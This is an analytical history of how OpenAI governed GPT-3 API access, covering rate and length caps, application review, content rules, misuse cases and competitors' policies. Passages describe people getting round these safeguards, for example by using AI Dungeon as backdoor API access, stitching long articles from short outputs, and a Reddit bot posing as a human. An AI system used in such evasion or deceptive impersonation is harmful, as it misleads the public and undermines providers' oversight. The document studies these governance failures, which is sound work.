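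At nine a minute, a user would reach the hourly limit in 15 minutes. Race's 25 headlines in five minutes would have been well within the limit. But if each generation were a tweet, a user could still have produced more than a thousand tweets in an eight-hour day. The limit would have stopped a script from generating a huge number of tweets overnight, though it would only have slightly hindered someone faking a local protest. OpenAI later noted that limits meant to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their spending.

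The developer in the blog thread was not persuaded by the distinction and asked what sense the rule made if the team could have GPT-3 suggest an idea and then rewrite the result as its own content. A user called itsanishjain (2021) replied that developers should think of GPT-3 as a helper only. A better answer might have been that a person who has to assemble and rewrite each article cannot produce 100,000 of them. This makes the rule a decent defence against content farms, though it does not stop a patient person from producing one convincing fake article.

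Customers still wanted articles. Dave Rogenmoser's company, first called Conversion.ai, later Jarvis and then Jasper, started with a tool for writing Facebook and Google ads. In *Dave Rogenmoser, CEO and co-founder of Jasper, on the generative AI opportunity*, Rogenmoser told Kaul that users soon asked for blog posts, so the company built an editor resembling Google Docs for longer text. In August 2021 Jarvis had nearly 30,000 paying subscribers, and Rogenmoser told Marketing Brew that at least 60–70% of its clients used it for pieces of around 500 words.

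It is unclear how this fitted the rule against generating entire posts, but users may have stayed within it by working in pieces. Jarvis produced a paragraph or more from a few keywords, and when it went wrong, the writer deleted the text and tried again. One marketer, Danny Veiga, estimated that Jarvis had done 80% of the work on a post and that the other 20% was mostly fact-checking. OpenAI could have counted this as assisted writing, although GPT-3 wrote most of the words.

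On 19 January 2022, OpenAI simplified its guidelines on copywriting and on writing and editing articles. The changelog gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether OpenAI dropped any limits or only explained them better. The market had moved a long way from the rule quoted in 2020. *Winning The Google Game*, a summary of a Wired report, counts at least 14 companies selling GPT-3 tools for text that ranks well in searches, including blog posts. One of them, ContentEdge, generated paragraphs containing words that appeared on pages Google already ranked highly. People still chose and edited the text, which may have distinguished these products from the "scalable" ones OpenAI had refused.

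### The length caps and the pilot

OpenAI also capped how much text an application could generate at a time, whatever the text was for. It explained in a footnote to its March 2022 post that it feared long misleading articles like those in earlier influence operations. There was some basis for this fear, since participants in a study by Brown and colleagues could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

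A cap was also easy to enforce because reviewers only had to check one number on the form. They could hardly have checked whether every article a product might generate would be honest.

Developers with legitimate reasons to generate long text, such as the blogging companies, kept running into the caps. OpenAI ran its pilot of longer text with "a small number of customers" to learn when it could safely allow it. The caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short content that boosts engagement with misleading material might be the greater risk.

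The caps might have failed because a user could still assemble a long article from several outputs. Many violations also don't require long text. For example, OpenAI encountered spam for dubious medical products, which needs only a sentence and a link.

OpenAI published almost nothing about how it ran the pilot. It did not name the customers or say how many there were, how it chose them, how long the pilot lasted, or what lengths it compared. It also did not publish violation rates or explain how it detected violations. Jarvis or Copysmith may have taken part, which would help explain their long outputs, but there is no evidence that either did.

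These gaps matter because a small pilot could easily have shown no difference even if one existed. If one user in 1,000 tries to break the rules, a pilot covering 500 users would more likely than not include no such person, and the caps would appear to make no difference. OpenAI also had good reason to choose customers it trusted, and people planning an influence operation would not have volunteered. The pilot is fairly good evidence that established companies could offer longer text to their ordinary customers without much trouble, but it provides little evidence of what a determined propagandist would do with the same freedom.

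Counting violations also doesn't show whether a cap on text length made them less harmful, which is part of its purpose. If a cap meant that someone produced a clumsy paragraph instead of a convincing fake report, that would still count as one violation, but it would do less harm.

A test of long text cannot show that short text is worse, so OpenAI needed other evidence for its conclusion about short content. It probably drew on misuse it had seen elsewhere on the API, though the footnote is unclear on this. If OpenAI was right, its ban on tweet generators was better targeted than its length caps, and its early openness to "shorter form uses" was less cautious than it seemed.

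Later cases support part of that view. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to mass-produce social media posts, according to its *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025). The posts criticised a Taiwanese influencer, among other targets, and the operators also had ChatGPT draft their internal performance reviews. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators who wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese criticising American data centres. They posed as Americans from varied backgrounds, a scheme almost identical to the bus-lane one but larger.

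Such campaigns don't necessarily work. In another case, accounts on X posted generated replies to associates of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, with several variations on one theme. OpenAI found that most of the accounts had no followers, most received no replies, and real users' comments usually outnumbered theirs. These cases show that propagandists want short posts, as OpenAI had come to expect, but not that short posts do more damage than long articles.

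The OpenAI usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 prohibit spam, impersonation, political campaigning and election interference in any format. They do not mention tweet generators or set a maximum length for articles.

### Posting under one's own name

OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* allowed people to post their own prompts and completions on social media, or use GPT-3 in a livestream, without submitting an application for review. They had to check each output before sharing it, attribute it to their own name or company, and label it as AI-generated so clearly that no user could miss it. People taking requests from an audience were supposed to use good judgement about which prompts to enter.

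People who followed these rules could not astroturf, because every post would carry a real name and a label. OpenAI had little means of enforcing the rules on anyone else, because text that had left the Playground looked like any other text.

Authors could also publish books and stories written partly with GPT-3. They had to explain, in a foreword or somewhere similar, how they and the model had shared the drafting and editing, and could not present the work as wholly human or wholly AI-generated. OpenAI supplied a sample statement in which the author takes "ultimate responsibility" for the publication. The policy excluded subjects including political campaigns, adult content and spam. OpenAI left political campaigns off this list in a later version, *Sharing & publication policy*, but authors still had to follow the company's content policy.

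In the earlier version, OpenAI also told anyone building a social media application to get approval "before commencing". Until they had approval, they could demonstrate it to investors or at a hackathon if they made clear that OpenAI had not approved it for launch.

The two sets of rules could treat identical text differently. A marketer who generated a lemonade advertisement in the Playground and posted it had to label it as AI-generated. OpenAI wrote the sharing policy for people using the API directly and did not make clear whether a marketer who got the same advertisement from Copy.ai also had to label it.

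## What the review caught, missed and cost

OpenAI gave its fullest account of how people misused GPT-3 in a March 2022 post that also described its pilot of longer text. It wrote that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" whose aims ranged well beyond disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Its early risk assessments had given both less prominence than influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

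### Review and monitoring

The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not define "actor". If actors were developers, 300 out of 30,000 would be 1%. If they were end users, the share would be far smaller, since a single popular application could have tens of thousands of users.

OpenAI also did not explain how it found these people, but its references to detection and to misuse "in the wild" suggest that staff noticed most of them while they were using GPT-3, not when they applied. The figure is therefore better evidence of what monitoring caught than of what the pre-launch review caught. However, it does not prove that reviewers approved harmful products. A spammer could have worked in the Playground, which needed no review, or used an approved marketing tool for a purpose its developer did not intend.

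Any successes of the review would have left less evidence. Someone who wanted to build a spam tool might have read the guidelines and given up. OpenAI had written its rules with political disinformation in mind, so the review may be one reason so much of the misuse OpenAI found took other forms. Few propagandists may have wanted GPT-3 yet, as Brown and colleagues' monitoring of forums had suggested, or those who used it may have escaped notice. OpenAI believed it had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but it gave no figures to support this. It admitted that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

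Monitoring also depended on anticipating misuse. In March 2021 GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 37,500 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI therefore built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Cameron told Shevlane about one for political content, which could help reveal whether someone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election. That classifier would miss an advertisement for a fake cure. But once staff knew about a new problem, they could build a classifier for it and check the applications already running, whereas a new question on the review form would reach only developers who had yet to apply.

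OpenAI's post listed use-case reviews with token quotas and rate limits as processes that "help keep a pulse on usage", and did not present review as sufficient on its own. This role is modest but useful, because knowing an application's purpose helps someone assess its output. For example, text about medicines is easier to judge when the reader knows that the application is supposed to answer questions for a shoe shop.

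### Approval at one moment

Reviewers judged an application before the public had used it, and the five-person rule left them very little experience to judge it by. A trial with five people would rarely include anyone who tried to make the program write something abusive, but a product with 10,000 customers might well attract several.

OpenAI did check some applications after launch. Robin told Shevlane that staff from its policy, safety and other teams met regularly to discuss problems with the API. They could ask a developer for test accounts and try to misuse the product. They could also check automatically that an application still put a required prompt at the start of every request. This would detect a developer who had dropped the prompt, but not a user who had got around it.

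Latitude's AI Dungeon is the best-documented case of harm that emerged after launch. In a New York Times essay of October 2025, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team, described a crisis in spring 2021 over a prominent customer's role-playing game. The game was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children, and sometimes the model introduced them itself. Adler does not name the game, but the details match AI Dungeon. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports a similar estimate, of a third, which a security researcher made from data exposed by flaws in AI Dungeon. Shevlane and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* credit OpenAI's monitoring with the discovery, but Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's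 *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories and approached OpenAI. Neither account credits a pre-launch review with finding the problem. AI Dungeon's announcement of the upgrade shows that Latitude had moved the game to GPT-3 by early August 2020, after "several weeks of collaboration with OpenAI". OpenAI's public rules did not yet mention a production review, and it is not known whether the game ever passed one.

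OpenAI could have cut off AI Dungeon, but Shevlane points out that banning a use it had previously permitted would disrupt its own customers, so it had a reason to hold back. He expected OpenAI to ask for changes in such cases, as it did here. OpenAI could formally revoke an approval, but doing so became harder as the product grew.

### Problems without a policy

A reviewer could have found AI Dungeon's sexual content by playing the game. A reporter for Utah Business turned off its safe mode, played a princess setting out to rescue a kingdom, and ended up in an extremely graphic story on the first attempt. But a reviewer who saw this in 2020 might not have known what to do about it.

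Adler recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that OpenAI had no content policy when he joined in December 2020. It had rules about uses, including obvious ones such as a ban on illegal surveillance, but it had not decided where to draw the line on erotica or on violence against racial groups. A reviewer could learn from a list of permitted uses that a game was acceptable, but not what its characters were allowed to do to one another.

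In its 2022 post, OpenAI admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it lacked clear policies. According to Adler's essay, staff debated users' freedom for months before they prohibited erotic uses. Adler says they worried more about how attached people became to chatbots than about erotica itself, and they had no tools for managing erotic uses safely. OpenAI published content guidelines in November 2021, 17 months after the API's launch.

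Some of the delay came from the difficulty of writing rules. For example, Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI was happy for a researcher to show GPT-3 to a few friends or quote it in a paper, but did not want the same researcher to put it on a screen during a public talk and ask it about Muhammad. Cameron found it very hard to write binding terms that made this distinction.

OpenAI also needed accurate tools to enforce its policy. Adler described its early content filter as "really, really inaccurate", although it was the best the company had. One of Adler's first projects was to adjust the confidence threshold at which the filter flagged text, which improved enforcement and caused customers less trouble. The filter's inaccuracy affected the review directly, because OpenAI made using the filter a condition of approval for some applications, including summarisers. A developer could meet that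 condition and still have an application that let through much of what the filter was meant to block.

### Misuse through other people's applications

People who had never applied to OpenAI could reach GPT-3 through someone else's product. AI Dungeon let players write their own opening for a story, so a player could type the start of an essay instead and the game would continue it. This would give the player something close to free use of the API without joining the waitlist.

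Latitude tried to block "backdoor access" to the API by having the weaker GPT-2 write the first reply to a custom opening, its chief executive, Nick Walton, explained on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020). Walton had noticed people using the game to test GPT-3, and warned that they were getting a poor impression of it. Latitude had also trained its version of GPT-3 further on text adventures and cut off some of its output.

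The measure made the game an awkward substitute for the API but did not prevent people from using it as one. GPT-2 wrote only the first reply, and GPT-3 took over as soon as the player typed an action. Someone who wanted an essay could presumably have ignored the first reply and asked again. A stricter design would have annoyed the paying players for whom Latitude had bought access to GPT-3.

The AskReddit bot used a similar route in the autumn of 2020. It posted as "thegentlemetre" for more than a week, about once a minute when active. A Reddit user noticed that its answers resembled those of Philosopher AI, a website that used GPT-3 to write short texts on subjects visitors chose. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that the site's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the text came from Philosopher AI. He suspected that someone had automated requests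 to the site, and found that its bot detection seemed to be broken. The posts stopped after he promised to fix it.

Many of the bot's answers were harmless, such as a story about people living in lift shafts. But when someone asked formerly suicidal users what had helped them, the bot invented a past in which its parents and teachers had kept it alive. That answer received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (Cuthbertson, 2020) reports that the bot also posted to a science forum.

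Ayfer had installed the kind of safeguard that OpenAI asked developers about, and it failed in use. Whether OpenAI had reviewed Philosopher AI by then is unknown, but a reviewer would have had trouble predicting the failure from a form and a video. A limit on requests might not have helped either, because at one post a minute the bot would have stayed well within the limits OpenAI later set for blog-writing tools. The bot was noticed because it posted so quickly, and an operator who posted three times a day would have been much harder to notice.

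### What developers paid

Waiting a couple of days for OpenAI's first reply was probably a small part of the burden on an honest developer. The larger risk was spending weeks on a product that OpenAI would then refuse. jkane asked for examples of successful requests and suggested that OpenAI could make up realistic ones. Another developer wanted to learn about refusals as well. A developer with a question about summarisers suggested that reviews of borderline cases would help people understand how OpenAI thought.

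These were sensible requests. Published court judgments let people learn from other people's cases, but a developer who received OpenAI's decision by email learned only about their own. Publishing decisions would also have had drawbacks, since the applications described unreleased products and a detailed refusal might help someone disguise a spam tool. OpenAI could have avoided most of these problems by publishing invented examples, as jkane suggested.

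OpenAI gave developers practical help. Its staff might suggest a specific change to an application, such as adding user log-ins, and it supplied safety tools such as the content filter. Cameron told Shevlane that it made sense to assume developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", so OpenAI should make the safe choice the easy one. For a two-person company with no safety staff, free advice and a ready-made filter could be worth more than the days lost to the review. But this help could not protect developers from later rule changes, such as the one that had disrupted a chatbot team halfway through its work.

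Latitude had the most damaging experience of this kind on record. It agreed with OpenAI that it should prohibit stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, but it objected to the deadline. It could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked much of the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. On 26 April 2021 it began testing a filter without telling players. According to Utah Business, a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. One player told Vice that the game would no longer let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. Latitude's system also automatically banned some players by mistake, in some cases for text the model had written. To satisfy OpenAI, staff read players' stories until August, which many players considered an invasion of privacy. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8,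 fell to 2.6.

OpenAI had good reason to demand quick action against sexual stories about children. Latitude shared the blame, since Walton had told Utah Business in February that Latitude did not intend to police what players wrote. But the two companies could have avoided much of the rush by agreeing on what the game could generate before it moved to GPT-3. Latitude could then have built and tested a filter at its own pace.

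The models were also part of the problem. Latitude found and removed unsafe material in the text it had used for its own training, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe data too. OpenAI's 2022 post lends this some support. The company had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, a problem that no review of Latitude's design could have fixed.

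In August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude agreed on a compromise, which Techdirt quotes. Latitude would send any player input that triggered OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking it. Players got fewer false alarms but slower replies. This kept the flagged requests away from GPT-3, though players could still get much of the same text from Latitude's models. Other players had already left for NovelAI, a start-up that planned to use an open model OpenAI did not control. NovelAI's chat server gained more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before the product had reached early testing.

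### Cohere and AI21 Labs

Customers could also turn to other companies that sold access to models like GPT-3. Two of them, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, had published usage guidelines very similar to OpenAI's by early 2022, according to Shevlane. He found that many mentions of AI21's name in its terms of use mistakenly linked to OpenAI's charter, which suggests that AI21 had copied from OpenAI. Robin thought that OpenAI was setting norms for the industry and that API providers rarely reviewed each product before launch.

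Cohere adopted a similar review. An undated version of its *Usage Guidelines*, stored in November 2025, requires every developer to describe their use and have it approved. The guidelines prohibit automated posting to social media and astroturfing, in which one person uses generated text under many identities that appear to be independent. Developers are supposed to report apparent violations within 24 hours. They may attack the system to test it if they disclose any forbidden text it produces.

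AI21 Labs relied more on general conditions. Its *Responsible use* guidelines, as of August 2024, let developers who followed them serve live users "without any additional approval". They set a 100-person limit on automatic posting unless a person checked the text first. AI21's example of a permitted product was a bot for a team's seven-person Slack channel. OpenAI's five-person rule would have required a review of that bot in 2021. AI21 Studio's guidelines still contained both rules in August 2026.

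AI21 replaced some of a reviewer's judgement with measurable requirements. An application with more than 100 users a month needed a way for them to report harmful text. Each prompt also had to contain at least 60 characters written by the developer, presumably to stop people from selling bare access to the model. Checking these requirements takes less work than reading thousands of forms, but developers can more easily satisfy them without achieving their purpose. For example, the instruction "Continue the following text in any style that the user requests" is 63 characters long, so it meets the minimum, but it leaves an application open-ended.

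These documents are too late to show what either company required in 2021, and there is evidence that AI21 was stricter then. In August 2021, AI21 Labs announced that anyone could sign up to use its new model, and contrasted this with GPT-3. But it capped how much text these users could generate. Developers who wanted to serve "production-scale traffic" had to apply for a custom model, and AI21 reviewed every such application by hand. At that time, the companies may have differed mainly in when they reviewed a product, with OpenAI doing so at its sixth user and AI21 when the product outgrew the cap.

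AI21's later rules prove that a provider could sell a language model commercially without approving each product. It is unclear whether this was as safe as OpenAI's approach or Cohere's, because there are no comparable incident figures for the three companies. Simple counts of abusers could also mislead. If OpenAI had found 300 abusers and AI21 had found 30, OpenAI might have had weaker rules, ten times as many users, or better detection. A fair comparison would need the same definition of abuse, the number of users or words at each company, and an estimate of how much abuse each had missed.

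The companies' rules also affected one another. Adler said that when a rival allowed a use without a safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in OpenAI's decision. If people could already get the same thing elsewhere, OpenAI would add little risk by offering it. Adler considered this reasonable in a single case but worried that each company would use the others' concessions to justify its own. Robin had a similar concern about open models, which could undercut OpenAI's requirement for a human in the loop and its bans on malicious uses. A strict provider could lose customers to a looser one without preventing the harm. OpenAI had reason to fear this after players left AI Dungeon for NovelAI.

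## The end of the waitlist and of prior approval

OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, about three months after AI21 Labs had let anyone sign up for its rival model. OpenAI (2021) announced that developers in supported countries could open an account and start experimenting "right away". They still had usage quotas and needed approval before an application went live. They could let up to five people try an application, but had to send OpenAI the review form and a video before letting anyone else use it.

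Press coverage often missed this distinction, though Axios reported the same day that production-scale applications would still need approval. VentureBeat correctly wrote that any developer in a supported country could begin integrating GPT-3 into an app or service, but did not mention that OpenAI would have to review the result. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would keep reviewing individual projects. IT Pro had asked the company but did not get a reply in time. Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* said the API was now "open to everyone" and that people could download it, though nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-3.

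OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. It mentioned the review that remained only in passing, in a sentence about what its safety work allowed it to do, so a hurried reporter could easily have mistaken it for background.

### Nine kinds of prohibited content

OpenAI published its first content guidelines the same week. The older use-case guidelines dealt with products, so they barely applied to people who only typed requests into the Playground. Opening the API to everyone brought in many more of these users, which is probably why OpenAI made the two changes together.

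OpenAI prohibited users from knowingly generating, or letting others generate, nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. "Knowingly" mattered because GPT-3 could produce offensive text that nobody had requested. AI Dungeon players broke the rule if they asked for sexual content, but not if an innocent story turned sexual unprompted.

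The definitions varied in breadth. OpenAI banned text that promoted or glorified violence, so a murder mystery was presumably acceptable. The self-harm rule also banned text that "depicts" the act, which could include a serious novel about anorexia. The political category covered any attempt to influence the political process. Read literally, that included a resident's honest letter to the council about a bus lane.

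Some of this only wrote down existing policy. OpenAI had always prohibited hate speech, for instance, saying it conflicted with the company's charter. But the ban on adult content did tighten the rules. OpenAI defined adult content as content meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness. A romance novelist who had used the Playground to draft love scenes in October could no longer do so in late November.

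OpenAI said its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use" of adult material. It was testing filters for particular categories with some customers and intended to allow acceptable uses in some of them as the filters improved. This fits part of Steven Adler's account of the ban, but OpenAI did not mention in the announcement the worry about attachment that Adler stressed.

### Better safeguards or more customers

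OpenAI said that progress on safety had allowed it to end the waitlist. In March 2022, the company wrote that it had done so "after building more confidence" in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Peter Welinder, its vice-president of products and partnerships, told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low".

That rate is limited evidence. OpenAI measured it while the waitlist was still keeping people out, so it was a poor guide to how people who joined afterwards would behave. It also counted only the misuse that OpenAI had found. Poor detection would produce a low rate too, and Adler had thought the early content filter very inaccurate.

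In its announcement, OpenAI listed improvements including the Instruct models, which were versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions better, features for answering questions more truthfully, and a free content filter. The first two would have reduced accidents but done less to prevent deliberate misuse, since a model that follows instructions well can also follow a spammer's. The filter was more relevant, but OpenAI already had one in March 2021, eight months before it ended the waitlist. OpenAI's ability to monitor for misuse was the improvement that mattered most for letting in strangers, but the company mentioned it only briefly and published no measurements of how good the monitoring had become.

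Adler's account gives some independent support to OpenAI's explanation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that after adjusting the early filter, he worked on a new one and then on the moderation API, a tool that checks text against OpenAI's content rules. According to OpenAI, by March 2022 it had its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It is unknown how many were working by November 2021.

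OpenAI also had commercial reasons to open up. Its business was growing despite the waitlist, and in March 2021 it reported more than 300 applications and 4.5 billion words generated a day. That is about 6 billion tokens, at the usual rate of about four tokens to three words. At the prices on OpenAI's review form, that much output would have cost customers about $360,000 a day with davinci, or $36,000 with the smaller curie, before any discounts and without counting their prompts. In the same post, OpenAI invited developers to build in health care, climate science, education and productivity, and offered API access for hackathons, although other customers were still on the waitlist.

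The waitlist cost OpenAI business. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, told Voicebot that "everyone and their brother" had wanted to try the model in the summer of 2020 and that OpenAI had deliberately stunted its own growth, for which he thought it deserved praise. By November 2021, though, some of those people were going to competitors because of OpenAI's restraint. Cohere and AI21 Labs sold similar models, and Microsoft had just launched its Azure OpenAI Service, which, as VentureBeat noted, offered GPT-3 itself to large companies.

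OpenAI staff had expected their lead to be short. The interviewee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said that GPT-3's training cost gave OpenAI a "tiny" advantage of "a year, at best". A short lead is a good commercial reason to sign up developers before they settle on another provider.

### The workload

The early numbers do not show that the review was becoming too much work for OpenAI as the business grew. Three hundred live applications in nine months comes to about 33 approvals a month. This count leaves out refusals and resubmissions, and it may include a few early partners who never went through the review. If reviewers sent back or refused as many requests as they approved, and spent two hours on each request, they would have needed about 130 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that the team responsible for OpenAI's products had about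 30 people when he joined in December 2020.

Open sign-up could have quickly increased the reviewers' workload. At the March 2021 ratio of roughly one live application for every hundred developers, half a million developers would have produced 5,000 applications, or more than 400 a month if they arrived evenly over a year. The actual number would probably have been lower, because casual users would have been less likely to launch anything. Still, the waitlist had limited how many products reviewers had to examine, and removing it put more pressure on them.

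Review also had a limitation that more staff could not fix. A reviewer had seen a two-minute video of each feature, but each application would have produced an average of 15 million words a day if the 300 applications had generated all the words in March 2021. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI wanted technology to do 95% of the work of controlling misuse because it was "so much higher leverage and more scalable" than people. This view concerned both safety and growth, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

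### What insiders say about the motives

Adler is the best source because he managed product safety during the period. He agreed with his interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI had become more permissive over the years. He said that better tools had let OpenAI be more precise about what it blocked, and that it had learned to build safer behaviour into the models themselves. Developers had once needed to put a filter around the model and generate a new answer when the first one failed, but OpenAI took over much of that work. Adler said OpenAI's philosophy had also changed, partly because other companies were allowing more. He was talking about OpenAI's policies in general, and did not say how much each reason mattered in November 2021.

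A group of Adler's colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Adler understood secondhand that they did not object to selling AI as such but thought OpenAI had done it too soon, partly because they questioned whether it had the technical means to govern how people used its models. If that is right, OpenAI's staff already disagreed about its safeguards a year before the company cited them as the reason for ending the waitlist.

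The adult-content ban is some evidence for the safety explanation, because OpenAI tightened its rules where it admitted that its filters were weak. A company that cared only about growth would have had little reason to ban a use that AI Dungeon had shown to be popular, especially in the same week it ended the waitlist. But sexual content had already caused OpenAI a great deal of trouble, and a business might ban it simply to protect its reputation with larger customers.

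Testing OpenAI's monitoring would help show whether better safeguards or competition led it to end the waitlist. The company could have planted abusive requests among ordinary ones and measured how many it caught. If the rate had risen from, say, 40% at the start of 2021 to 95% by November, OpenAI's explanation would be convincing. If the rate had hardly changed, competition would seem the more likely cause. It would also help to know whether staff had written down in advance what the safeguards must achieve before the waitlist could end, and whether accounts opened after 18 November were misused more often than older ones. In March 2022 OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but no figures of this kind have come to light.

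The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI wanted to open the API because of commercial pressure, and became willing to do so as its monitoring improved. The company had planned from the beginning to broaden access gradually. In July 2021 Altman told a conference that safe AI required "iterative deployment" with "the ability to pull it back", according to Shevlane. Welinder made a similar argument to Axios, saying that OpenAI could start "when the stakes are low" and build up its tools and organisation from there. Neither argument explains why OpenAI chose November 2021.

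### How OpenAI dismantled the review

OpenAI removed the review in stages, and it lasted almost a year longer than the waitlist. OpenAI's changelog gives a reliable date for each stage but usually covers it in a single line, so the details often have to come from other sources.

On 9 March 2022, OpenAI reorganised the guidelines into "App Review" and replaced the long pre-launch form with a simplified one. Six days earlier, it had written that it was working towards safety requirements that would be effective and clear while "minimizing excessive friction" for developers.

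On 7 June OpenAI reorganized the guidelines again, into categories of application with the requirements for each. The later changes depended on this, because developers can check their own products against written requirements. Under the 2021 guidelines, developers in the case-by-case group had to wait for a reviewer's opinion, so they could not certify their own compliance.

OpenAI also described approval to the rest of the industry as optional. Five days before the June revision, it published *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs. The three companies recommended that providers publish usage guidelines, prohibit harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and build systems to enforce their rules. They wrote that these systems "may include" rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications before production access, and monitoring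 for unusual activity.

The companies had a practical reason for leaving this open. They hoped the principles would also be useful to organisations that published their models for anyone to download, and those organisations cannot approve what people build. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all added supportive comments, and might have hesitated if the statement had committed them to reviewing applications. Shevlane's interviewee Robin had described OpenAI's reviews as a way to set norms for the industry, but by June 2022 OpenAI was not asking even its closest imitators to treat review as a norm.

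On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval before launching an application. They still had to submit it, but could launch it at once if it complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also moved to what it called an "outcomes-based approach", presumably meaning that it would judge applications more by what they produced and less by how developers had built them.

A surviving App Registration form matches this arrangement. OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences, where the earlier form had allowed five lines. It also asked for a single screen recording of under two minutes showing what the application did, who it was for and which safety features the developer wanted to point out. OpenAI told developers not to bother with a script or editing, and it no longer specified that the recording should include an irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers had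 to send end-user IDs, which would have let OpenAI trace abuse to one person and deal with that person without shutting down the whole product.

Developers had mixed reactions to the change. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one called it "a sort of self-assessment" and another said that the old procedure had involved long delays, which suggests that approval sometimes took longer than OpenAI's two-day target. A third participant liked the speed but worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Someone proposed approval in principle before launch, so that developers would not lose time and money if OpenAI blocked the finished application.

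That developer's worry was reasonable. Under the old review, a company that had misread the rules found out before it had customers, but now it might not find out until its product stopped working. Honest developers with simple applications gained most from the change, because they no longer had to wait for an approval they nearly always received. Developers in the grey areas could also launch without prior approval, but they took on more of the risk. Participants in the thread hoped that OpenAI's staff would have more time to answer questions, but when one asked where to send them, the person who had suggested this admitted it was only a wish.

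OpenAI dropped the registration requirement 15 days later, on 9 November 2022, and said it would watch for violations with a combination of automated and manual methods. In *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a developer quoted OpenAI's reason, that the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction".

Ending prior approval could prevent more misuse if staff who had been reading forms from honest applicants investigated suspicious accounts instead. Monitoring also covers what people actually do, including anything they left off the form. However, OpenAI lost its simplest way of learning what an application was for, and it published nothing to show that the benefits outweighed this loss.

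The developer who quoted the announcement wanted to know whether OpenAI now allowed applications in which each user supplied their own API key, and could find no rule against it. Someone replied that forum members had "gone around on this before" without a definite answer. Under prior approval, a reviewer's decision would at least have answered the question for the developer's own product.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* listed the removal of pre-launch review among changes the company had made after six months of collecting feedback from API customers, and said that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" the change.

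### One set of rules

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI merged its use-case and content policies. Developers now had a list of prohibited uses and a shorter list of conditions, and they did not need OpenAI's prior approval. If OpenAI found that a product broke the rules, it might ask the developer to make changes, or suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations.

Several uses that had been hard to get approved became acceptable with a label. In 2020 a developer reported that OpenAI would not support automatic news articles on political or medical subjects. Under the merged policies, a consumer product could generate or summarise news if it told users that it used AI and explained the possible limitations. Chatbots had to disclose that they were automated, but OpenAI no longer required them to keep to named topics. A product could simulate another person with that person's consent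 or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", a condition that Joshua Barbeau's imitation of his late fiancée could have met with a label.

OpenAI remained strict about some subjects, and some of its rules became stricter. It prohibited adult content, dating apps, political campaigning, and tailored legal or financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed. It also barred applications from telling people whether they had a particular health condition. Applying these rules still required judgement, for example about when general information about mortgages became tailored advice. Developers now made the first decision, and OpenAI might never review it.

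### Where OpenAI still requires approval

Under the usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, an ordinary application needs no approval from OpenAI. Some of the safeguards that reviewers used to request are now standing rules. For example, OpenAI prohibits developers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, credit, insurance and medicine. In 2021 a reviewer might have told a tenant-screening company to add human review, which the policies now require. The company can appeal if it thinks OpenAI has enforced a rule wrongly.

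Uses for national security, law enforcement or intelligence do require OpenAI's review and approval. A police force, unlike a law firm, would need approval to summarise witness statements. Approved customers must still follow the other rules. They must also preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and follow OpenAI's principles on mass domestic surveillance.

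OpenAI can also let named partners do some things that it prohibits for everybody else. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises about compliance. Any permission covers only that partner, that use and the agreed conditions. Reviewers asked similar questions in September 2020, but they did so to decide whether a developer could do something ordinary, such as putting a question-answering tool on a shop's website.

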